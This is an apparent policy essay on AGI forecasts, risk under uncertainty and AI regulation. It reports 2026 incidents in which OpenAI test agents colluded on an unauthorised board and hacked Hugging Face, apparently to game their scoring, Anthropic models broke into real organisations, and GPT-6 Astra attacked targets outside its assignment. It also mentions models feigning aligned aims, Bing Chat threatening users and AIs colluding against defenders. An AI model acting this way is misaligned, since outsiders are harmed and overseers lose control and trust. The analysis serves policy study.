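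Risk scientists have long worked with poor numbers. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they often use subjective probabilities where frequencies aren't enough, and interpret them as an assessor's beliefs given the available evidence. They may also give a range. Suppose a legislator can only narrow the chance of catastrophe to between 0.1% and 10%. If a measure would be justified even at 0.1%, she can vote for it without a more precise estimate. If it would be justified only above 5%, voting for it means assuming a chance in the upper part of the range, which she can't defend to a skeptic. This approach gives Narayanan and Kapoor much of what they want on burdensome restrictions, without discarding the forecasts.

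Even a forecaster who gives a range assumes that people know what could go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. In the first, described by the economist Frank Knight in 1921, people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. In the second, "radical uncertainty", they can't even think of all the events. The paper finds both kinds in advanced AI and argues that risk managers therefore have to consider scenarios without precedent.

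Price's argument predates both of these essays but applies to them. He observed that people facing a novel risk need rules of thumb, such as listening to experts who warn of danger, particularly when the warning is unwelcome. On this view, a government can't postpone its choice until someone produces an objective probability, because leaving AI companies alone is also a choice. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the same problem for loss of control, whose probability it calls particularly contested. If AI advances very quickly and models often only pretend to share their developers' aims, waiting for clear evidence might not leave enough time to prepare.

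Price is right that people should think about the risk even without a probability for it. He also says they should listen to experts "insofar as you can tell who they are", but in the 2022 tournament the AI experts' median estimate was eight times the superforecasters'. A legislator who followed his rule would listen to both groups but still wouldn't know whose figure to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

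### Is the risk "speculative"?

In the third part of their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one with "epistemic uncertainty about whether or not the true risk is zero". Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that observation or research could close. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid's course already determined whether it would hit, and further measurements settled the question. They contrast this with a 10% forecast of nuclear war within a decade, where the uncertainty exists mostly because nobody can know how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

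Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, a disaster caused by an AI whose goals differ from what people intended, in the same category as the asteroid. In the classic story, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. They doubt that anyone would give so much power to a machine that takes orders so literally. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception by AI systems a more serious problem, but one that engineers can work on.

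The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that this category is incoherent. Forecasts of nuclear war also rest on judgment. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. Two skilled teams differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the future would put either risk, nuclear war or AI, at 0% or 100%. Both could also be decided by facts we don't know, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case but thinks the difference is one of degree.

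*AI is not normal technology* (2026) puts AI in the other category, with nuclear war rather than asteroids, because how AI turns out will depend on billions of decisions about its use and on what hostile people do with it. That seems partly right, but an AI catastrophe would involve more than one kind of uncertainty. Experiments can show whether a training method tends to produce systems that hide their aims, but not whether a company under pressure would release such a system anyway. The distinction between the categories is therefore blurred, but it still helps to ask which parts of the uncertainty research could remove.

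The AI Futures Project also argues that, even if the category made sense, ranking its members lower would be a mistake. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst scenarios unlikely, because most of the world, most of the time, doesn't change very quickly. The base-raters were wrong, and the AI Futures Project thinks people make the same error when they relax about AI because the assumptions are unproven. It says that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were certainly safe.

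That principle is sound, though Covid doesn't show how often such warnings come true. The AI Futures Project itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, when nothing happened. Also, doctors in March 2020 could count the infected, whereas in mid-2025 nobody could point to an AI system that had escaped control and done serious damage.

The reply also interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as recommending neglect of speculative risks, though the AI Futures Project admits that they don't say so explicitly. They do want governments to fund research on AI risks and to adopt measures that would help even if the risk proved negligible. Their asteroid example also supports researching speculative risks. A 2% chance of impact was a speculative risk by their definition, and astronomers were right to keep measuring. But the astronomers had seven years, and nobody knows whether AI researchers have that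 long.

### What the surveys asked

Headlines about expert opinion on AGI often don't match the question the experts were asked. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) drew on a poll of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That statement contains no date, so the 76% would include a researcher who expected a new method to produce AGI within three years but not one who expected scaling to succeed in 2070. The poll does show that in early 2025 most respondents doubted that more computing power and data would be enough to produce AGI.

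The survey also found that 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Someone could hold this view about priorities and still expect AGI next year.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about dates for AGI, and it reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median answer was an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

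The panel's forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The panel put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, and 2050 is the halfway point only if AGI does arrive by 2100. A newspaper report that experts expect AGI in 2050 would overstate the forecast. The panel answered several months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

A question's wording can affect forecasts even more than its conditions. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close,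 yet they are 69 years apart. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the researchers who responded may not be typical of the field.

In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a fuller version, which among other things has to assemble a model car. In 2024, forecasters there gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition was too weak to matter much for policy.

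The AI Futures Project is mainly interested in another event, when AI begins to improve itself in a feedback loop. In mid-2025 it expected this within two to ten years. A system could do AI research well enough to start that loop and still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's test because it was a poor lawyer or psychotherapist. So someone who says 2030 and someone who says 2050 may disagree less than they seem to, because they may be forecasting different events. A legislator who worries about self-improving AI needs forecasts of when that loop will start, whatever year a panel gives for AGI.

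Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement over AGI forecasts. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace much of the rest to beliefs about history, such as whether technology as a whole keeps accelerating and how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Computer scientists have no special authority on how technologies have changed societies, so economists and historians ought to have a say in these forecasts too.

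### How the forecasts have fared

Experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's extinction forecasts to prefer those of the superforecasters, but on this question the superforecasters were less accurate than the AI experts.

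Progress in mathematics has since been just as abrupt. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

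Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions are failing. On forecasting, it cites the Forecasting Research Institute's projection that language models will match superforecasters by mid-2027, which is only an extrapolation. The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Whether giving to charity counts as acting against one's interests is debatable, but the result is evidence against the view that human persuaders are already near the limit of what is possible.

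Extrapolation has a poor record as well. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who reasoned from the growth of coal extraction in the 1900s that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. More recent forecasts have moved in both directions. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in November 2025 that AI was advancing somewhat more slowly than in the project's scenario *AI 2027*, and that he now expected AGI later, around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A government shouldn't time a law to a median that can shift by thirteen years between one survey and the next.

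Forecasters most often cite a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put that length at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, and found that it had doubled roughly every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR then put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond that length. It is therefore unclear from METR's chart whether the trend has since continued or slowed. Completing a task half the time is also a low standard for work in which mistakes have serious consequences.

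Other evidence suggests that good test results translate slowly into finished work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the large effects of AI will take decades, because organisations have to build applications and rearrange their work around them, as factories did with electricity.

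The AI Futures Project answers that the danger doesn't depend on ordinary firms. In its scenario, the important users of AI are the AI companies themselves, which adopt new models at once and use them to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic made the measurement itself, with help from its own models, so it is weak evidence about how near a feedback loop is. But it does measure the use of AI to develop AI, which the scenario depends on, whereas a slow rise in software downloads could be consistent with either side's view.

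### The incidents of 2026

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* listed observations of misalignment in current systems as one kind of evidence still missing on loss of control. Eighteen months later, there were many more such observations.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the test would score them. Anadolu Agency reported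 that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during its tests.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found related behaviour when it ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment without being asked. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

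People who worry about loss of control see this incident as an early case of it. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission and harmed outsiders, and their developer didn't realise it was responsible until a week after the attack ended. Nobody had given the agents a sinister goal. They were apparently trying to do well on a test, and broke into someone else's computers to do so. This is a small-scale example of the pattern that misalignment theorists had described for years.

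The less alarming interpretation is that the tests were badly configured. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, and inadequate barriers let them reach the real world. Anthropic said that its own evaluations were misconfigured. An agent whose job is to break into computers may treat any computer it can reach as part of the exercise, and on this view the remedy is better barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that the failures happened during testing, before anyone had trusted the models with hospitals or power grids. They could also point out that OpenAI responded by containing the agents and pausing some of its training, which is roughly how they expect organisations to learn.

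Bad configuration explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did, since OpenAI didn't tell them to organise themselves on a board of their own. Leaky barriers can't account for the British result either, because the simulation held and the model still went beyond its assignment. The British test is limited because the institute had the safeguards switched off, a model may behave differently on a real network, and two models are too few to show a trend. These limits leave open how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but it no longer seems reasonable to doubt that it occurs.

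AI agents can exceed their instructions and harm outsiders, so the true risk of that isn't zero, and by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition this part of the concern is no longer speculative. Misuse has also become harder to dismiss. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. *AI is not normal technology* considers engineered pathogens the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI, one that doesn't require an AI to have aims of its own.

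The larger claims remain speculative. None of the agents was a superintelligence, and their behavior doesn't show that superintelligence is possible or close, that a more capable system would seek lasting power instead of a better score, or that people would be unable to stop it. People did stop the agents in July, though rather late. The expectation that advanced AI would seek power comes mostly from a philosophical argument that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges recent versions of this argument, which it counts as one of the two most central arguments for existential risk from AI. It notes that the other, that self-improving AI would quickly surpass human intelligence, has also met objections. The Hugging Face agents are one example of a system seeking access it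 shouldn't have had in order to reach a goal, but the argument holds only if nearly every goal would lead a capable system to act this way, however developers train it.

The incidents give forecasters the start of a reference class. Researchers can now measure how often AI agents exceed their instructions, how much damage they do, and how long their developers take to notice. With enough cases, an insurer could set a premium for such incidents, but nobody could yet do the same for the risk of extinction.

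## Which policies make sense when experts disagree about AGI

A legislator who hears from one expert that AGI is close and from another that AI is an ordinary technology may look for a policy halfway between their recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that this is unlikely to work, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse.

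If a superintelligence is coming, there is a case for letting only a few organisations have the most powerful AI, since a government can watch a handful of companies but not thousands. If AI is an ordinary technology, the main danger comes from people using it against other people, and limiting access gives the few companies that have it more power over everyone else. Open release, which means publishing a model so that anyone can download and modify it, lets more people compete with the large companies, study the models and build defences, but nobody can take a model back if it turns out to be uncontrollable.

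A compromise between strict and permissive policies can have the drawbacks of both. Suppose a government requires a licence for the largest models but lets anyone publish models just below that size. The licence protects established companies from competition, and within a year or two the unlicensed models may be as capable as the ones legislators wanted to restrict.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

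Narayanan and Kapoor would build policy around resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm, whatever its source. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compared resilience with risk analysis, precaution and liability as ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution both require a government to identify the dangers before people use the technology widely, which is hard with AI. Liability makes companies pay after harm occurs, but victims may struggle to prove what caused it.

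Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

- **Strengthening society generally:** protecting democratic foundations that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building the capacity to respond:** funding research on AI risks, requiring transparency from developers, hiring technical experts into government, and cooperating internationally.
- **Defending against particular harms:** setting up early-warning systems, helping defenders such as software makers adopt AI, requiring reports of incidents, and protecting researchers and whistleblowers.
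- **Spreading AI and control over it:** promoting competition, including through open release, and having several regulators instead of one.

They call everything except the last group "no regret", meaning worth doing whether or not AGI comes soon. Spreading AI would help if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend it, and want governments to be ready to change course.

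They reject nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can build or obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build large models, and bans on open release, partly because they doubt governments could enforce it. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. As costs fall, a government would have to monitor more and smaller data centres, so it would need harsher restrictions to achieve the same effect.

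Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society fragile. If most hospitals and banks rely on the same two or three models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it everywhere, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A country that depends on keeping a model secret has few other defences when someone steals it. They would rather put defences where attackers do their damage. A terrorist who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs dangerous materials and equipment, and restricting those also hinders a terrorist who found the instructions online.

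Leicht's *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* adds a military risk. A country that can't get advanced AI may strike before its rival grows stronger. Leicht cites Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914 as cases where fear of a rival's technological progress helped escalate a conflict.

The AI Futures Project replies that ordinary defences work only against ordinary attackers. It borrows James Mickens's joke that a good password will stop any attacker except Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing will stop. Email filters may stop a criminal who writes scams with a chatbot, but a superintelligence would have far more skill and resources than any criminal. Giving defenders their own AI doesn't help if that AI is also misaligned, because it could make a deal with the attackers' AI.

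Resilience, the strategy Narayanan and Kapoor favour, may also be too slow if AGI comes soon. They find it reassuring that organisations will, they expect, take decades to absorb AI, but those organisations presumably include the hospitals and power companies that would have to use it for defence. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI changes things, and attackers are likely to be among them.

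The AI Futures Project also doubts that spreading AI helps governments respond to a shock. It points out that after a terrorist attack, officials could cut off a group's money more easily in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. But it denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies alone. It expects corporate AI to become dangerous well before open models do, and would rather regulate the companies or have the United States and China agree to slow down. It thinks such limits would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

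If this is right, the dilemma is weaker, because capping what the leading companies may build is different from reserving powerful AI for them. The July 2026 break-ins fit the view that danger will appear first inside companies, since the agents were running in OpenAI's own tests. But a cap still needs enforcement, and a treaty that relies on inspecting data centres gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper.

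Both sides want many of the same specific measures, including transparency requirements, incident reports, whistleblower protections and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

### A decision table

An example shows how a government might choose a policy without knowing which side is right. Suppose it has to pick one main policy, and that either AGI is near and dangerous or AI is an ordinary technology. The losses below are invented and include both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy.

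| Main policy | Loss if AGI is near | Loss if AI is ordinary | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and monitoring | 60 | 5 | 20 |
| Licensing | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Open release | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Regret is how much more a government loses under its chosen policy than it would have lost under the best policy for the situation that arises. If AGI is near, licensing is best, with a loss of 40, and the loss under transparency is 20 higher. If AI is ordinary, open release is best, and the loss under transparency is 5 higher. The largest regret from choosing transparency is therefore 20, compared with 30 for licensing and 60 for open release. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose transparency, and it can do so without estimating the probability that AGI is near.

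A government that is willing to use a probability can compare expected losses instead. If *p* is the chance that AGI is near, they are:

- Transparency: 5 + 55*p*
- Licensing: 30 + 10*p*
- Open release: 100*p*

Open release has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 11%, licensing when it is above about 56%, and transparency in between. If a legislator accepts the losses in the table, she can choose transparency with confidence even if she can only narrow *p* to between 15% and 50%.

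Those losses are as open to dispute as the probability. Suppose monitoring does little against AGI, so that the loss under transparency is 90 instead of 60. Transparency then doesn't beat both alternatives at any probability, and licensing has the smallest maximum regret. Licensing also has the smallest maximum regret if a lighter version would have a loss of only 15 in the ordinary world, and it then has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is above a third.

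Narayanan and Kapoor would change the table in the other direction. They think nonproliferation makes even catastrophic risks worse in the long run, so they might put the loss from licensing at 70 if AGI is near. Licensing would then be worse than transparency whether or not AGI is near, so no probability of AGI could justify it.

Adding an option that a government wouldn't choose can also change which policy minimises its largest regret. If the table included a ban on advanced AI, with a loss of 10 if AGI is near and 80 if AI is ordinary, the ban's largest regret would be 80, so a cautious government wouldn't choose it. But the ban would be the best policy if AGI is near, which would raise transparency's largest regret to 50. Licensing, at 30, would become the cautious choice, though neither policy had changed. Anyone who uses this method should ask who decided which options to include.

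### Promises to act later

Governments can also adopt a policy that imposes stricter duties once a measurable trigger is met, such as a particular test result. This lets people who disagree about when a danger will arrive agree now on what to do if it does. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to design a new pathogen gives up little by agreeing to strict rules for any model that can.

The value of a trigger depends heavily on whether people believe the government will act on it. In the example, a government could adopt transparency now and promise to introduce licensing if tests reveal a specified danger. Suppose that if AGI is near and the government keeps its promise, the loss is 45, slightly more than if it had started with licensing. If AI is ordinary, the tests find nothing and the loss stays at 5. Immediate licensing would then be better only if *p* were above about 83%. But if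 the government has only a one in three chance of keeping its promise, the expected loss with AGI near rises to 55, and immediate licensing is better once *p* passes about 63%.

Anthropic is an example of how such a promise can weaken. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a policy setting out the protections required at each level of AI capability. It committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level for which the company lacked adequate protections. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called this a "binary trigger".

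The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Anthropic explained that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others continued, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now places security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model among the measures for the industry.

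Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier pledge was always conditional. A footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protections. But many people had taken the pledge as binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them. The blogger TheZvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

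Anthropic also changed the condition that triggers its strictest measures. The previous version required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers. The new version replaces this condition with a single, higher threshold: a model that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. A company that sets its own thresholds can therefore change them, as well as withdraw the measures they trigger.

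Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the revision more favourably. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean a costly pause. The company also kept its existing protections and must now publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress, and eleven other companies with similar policies may treat the revision as permission to weaken theirs. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three further versions.

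If Anthropic is right that no company can reasonably stop alone, that is an argument for a legal trigger that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund agree, and think Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A law is harder to withdraw than a company policy, but legislators can postpone it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the European Union has postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A national law also can't bind developers that operate entirely in other countries.

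### How much evidence to demand

Someone has to decide what would count as proof that a model has reached a dangerous level, and researchers disagree about how much proof governments need before they act at all. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that governments should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, similarly appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that year.

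Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can prevent governments from ever getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but it may still associate different groups of people with different traits in subtler ways.

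Past success can also mislead. Casper and colleagues note that the shuttle *Challenger* flew nine times without disaster before it exploded. They also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies tried to avoid regulation for years by calling for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

Casper and colleagues also complained that the 2024 article didn't disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to companies. Readers should have been told about these ties, though they don't show that the argument was wrong. Bommasani and a larger group published a fuller version in *Science* in July 2025, which lists many such ties. It also concedes that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction, and recommends specific ways for governments to get more evidence while they wait.

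The 2025 article divides AI risks by how much is known about them. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations already cause harm. The evidence is only partial for large job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control. The article recommends judging new dangers by their marginal risk, meaning how much AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. This test is sensible for a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen, but less helpful for loss of control, because search engines don't pursue goals against their owners' wishes and so provide no baseline for comparison.

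The two camps disagree less than their exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they insist that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

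The remaining dispute is over whether to restrict a system that may be dangerous when conclusive evidence might arrive too late. Better reporting can't settle this, because the answer depends on how bad it would be to restrict a system needlessly or to act too late, and on how much time is left.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for process regulation. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessments, report serious incidents, and document how they would shut a system down. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, protect whistleblowers, and let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors.

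A legal duty to document dangers matters because companies can have good reasons not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw may help the other side in a lawsuit. If every developer has to document dangers, a company gains less by staying ignorant of them.

Independent researchers need protection as well. To find out how easily someone could misuse a model, they often have to trick it into ignoring its safeguards, which usually violates the developer's terms of service. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbour" for such work. The *Science* article endorses the idea, proposing protection from legal liability for researchers who follow agreed rules and report their findings responsibly. It also recommends better records of harm after release. The OECD,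 an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already tracks AI incidents, but there are no precise standards for who has to report an incident or what counts as one.

The decision table shows why such rules can be worthwhile even if they prevent no harm themselves. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. Transparency is then the best single policy, with an expected loss of 21.5. If the government could learn for certain whether AGI was near before choosing, it would pick licensing if it was and open release if it wasn't. Its expected loss would fall to 12, so the information would be worth 9.5. Real tests and reports would be worth less because they are never conclusive, and they would be worth nothing if they came too late or if no result could change the government's choice.

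Casper and colleagues respond to two objections. To the objection that documentation costs money, they reply that it costs far less than substantive restrictions and that the leading companies have already promised to do much of it. Opponents also fear that the information will lead to tougher laws later. They reply that such laws would be based on evidence, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy want. Their case is strongest for cheap measures such as registration. Independent audits and continuous monitoring cost more, particularly for a small developer, so the rules need criteria for which developers they cover.

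Most proposals use the computing power that went into training to decide which models to cover. Regulators can measure it before anyone uses the model, but it is a crude guide to danger because better methods let developers get more from the same computing power. Casper and colleagues defend it as possibly the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well. A company wrongly covered by a registration rule does some unnecessary paperwork, but a mistaken ban is much more expensive.

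### What the laws require

Recent laws on the most advanced AI mostly require companies to test, disclose and report, but not to get a licence. According to Williams and Freund, the laws in Europe, California and New York built on the companies' own safety policies.

**The EU AI Act** places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the developer can contest this and the European Commission can designate other models. A developer above the threshold must notify the Commission, test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

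Most of this would be worth having even if AGI never came. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights, and AI could cause these harms without being superintelligent. The duty to reduce risks is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making developers responsible for dangers that depend on how other people use their models, because developers can't foresee every use.

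**California's SB 53**, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

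SB 53 defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI could contribute to either without being AGI, so incident reports and whistleblower protections would be useful even in a world without AGI. The duty to report on internal models stems more from worries about AGI, but the Hugging Face attack has already given it a practical use.

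The law has gaps, though. It counts loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify unless it meets another part of the definition. A developer may also rewrite its safety framework, even to weaken its commitments, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans, and it uses much the same thresholds. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Faster reports would help other companies guard against the same failure, whether or not AGI is coming, and a permanent office gives the state staff who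 can learn to interpret them. The law adds less benefit and less cost where a company already complies in California.

The burden on companies can still grow as more states pass their own laws, such as Illinois' SB 315. Complying with each law may take little work, but a company that has to report the same incident to several regulators, under different definitions and deadlines, spends time on forms that it could spend on fixing the problem. A shared reporting standard would preserve most of the laws' benefit with less duplicate work.

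Whether the laws last may depend more on the people who enforce them than on their wording. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in 2024 and found broad agreement that AI regulation will stay relevant mainly through implementation and enforcement, and less through its scope or technical detail. Hardly any of the experts came from industry, but the finding is plausible, because a report on a dangerous model does little good if nobody at the agency that receives it can understand it.

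Officials also need the power to respond. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. SB 53 lets California fine a developer for failing to report a danger or to follow its own framework, but it doesn't let the state stop a developer that has honestly reported a danger and decided to go ahead.

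## The charge that belief in AGI works like a religion

Some critics object more to the way people believe in AGI than to the evidence about it. They compare the believers to a church, a doomsday sect or a circle of conspiracy theorists, and a few conclude that governments should discount the warnings. The comparison is older than ChatGPT, and critics mean different things by it.

### Who makes the comparison

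In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, compared the beliefs in popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. He found three elements in both: alienation within the world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the hope of living there in a purified body. He drew above all on the books of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who both expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon and people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They also expect machines to bring back the dead as detailed simulations.

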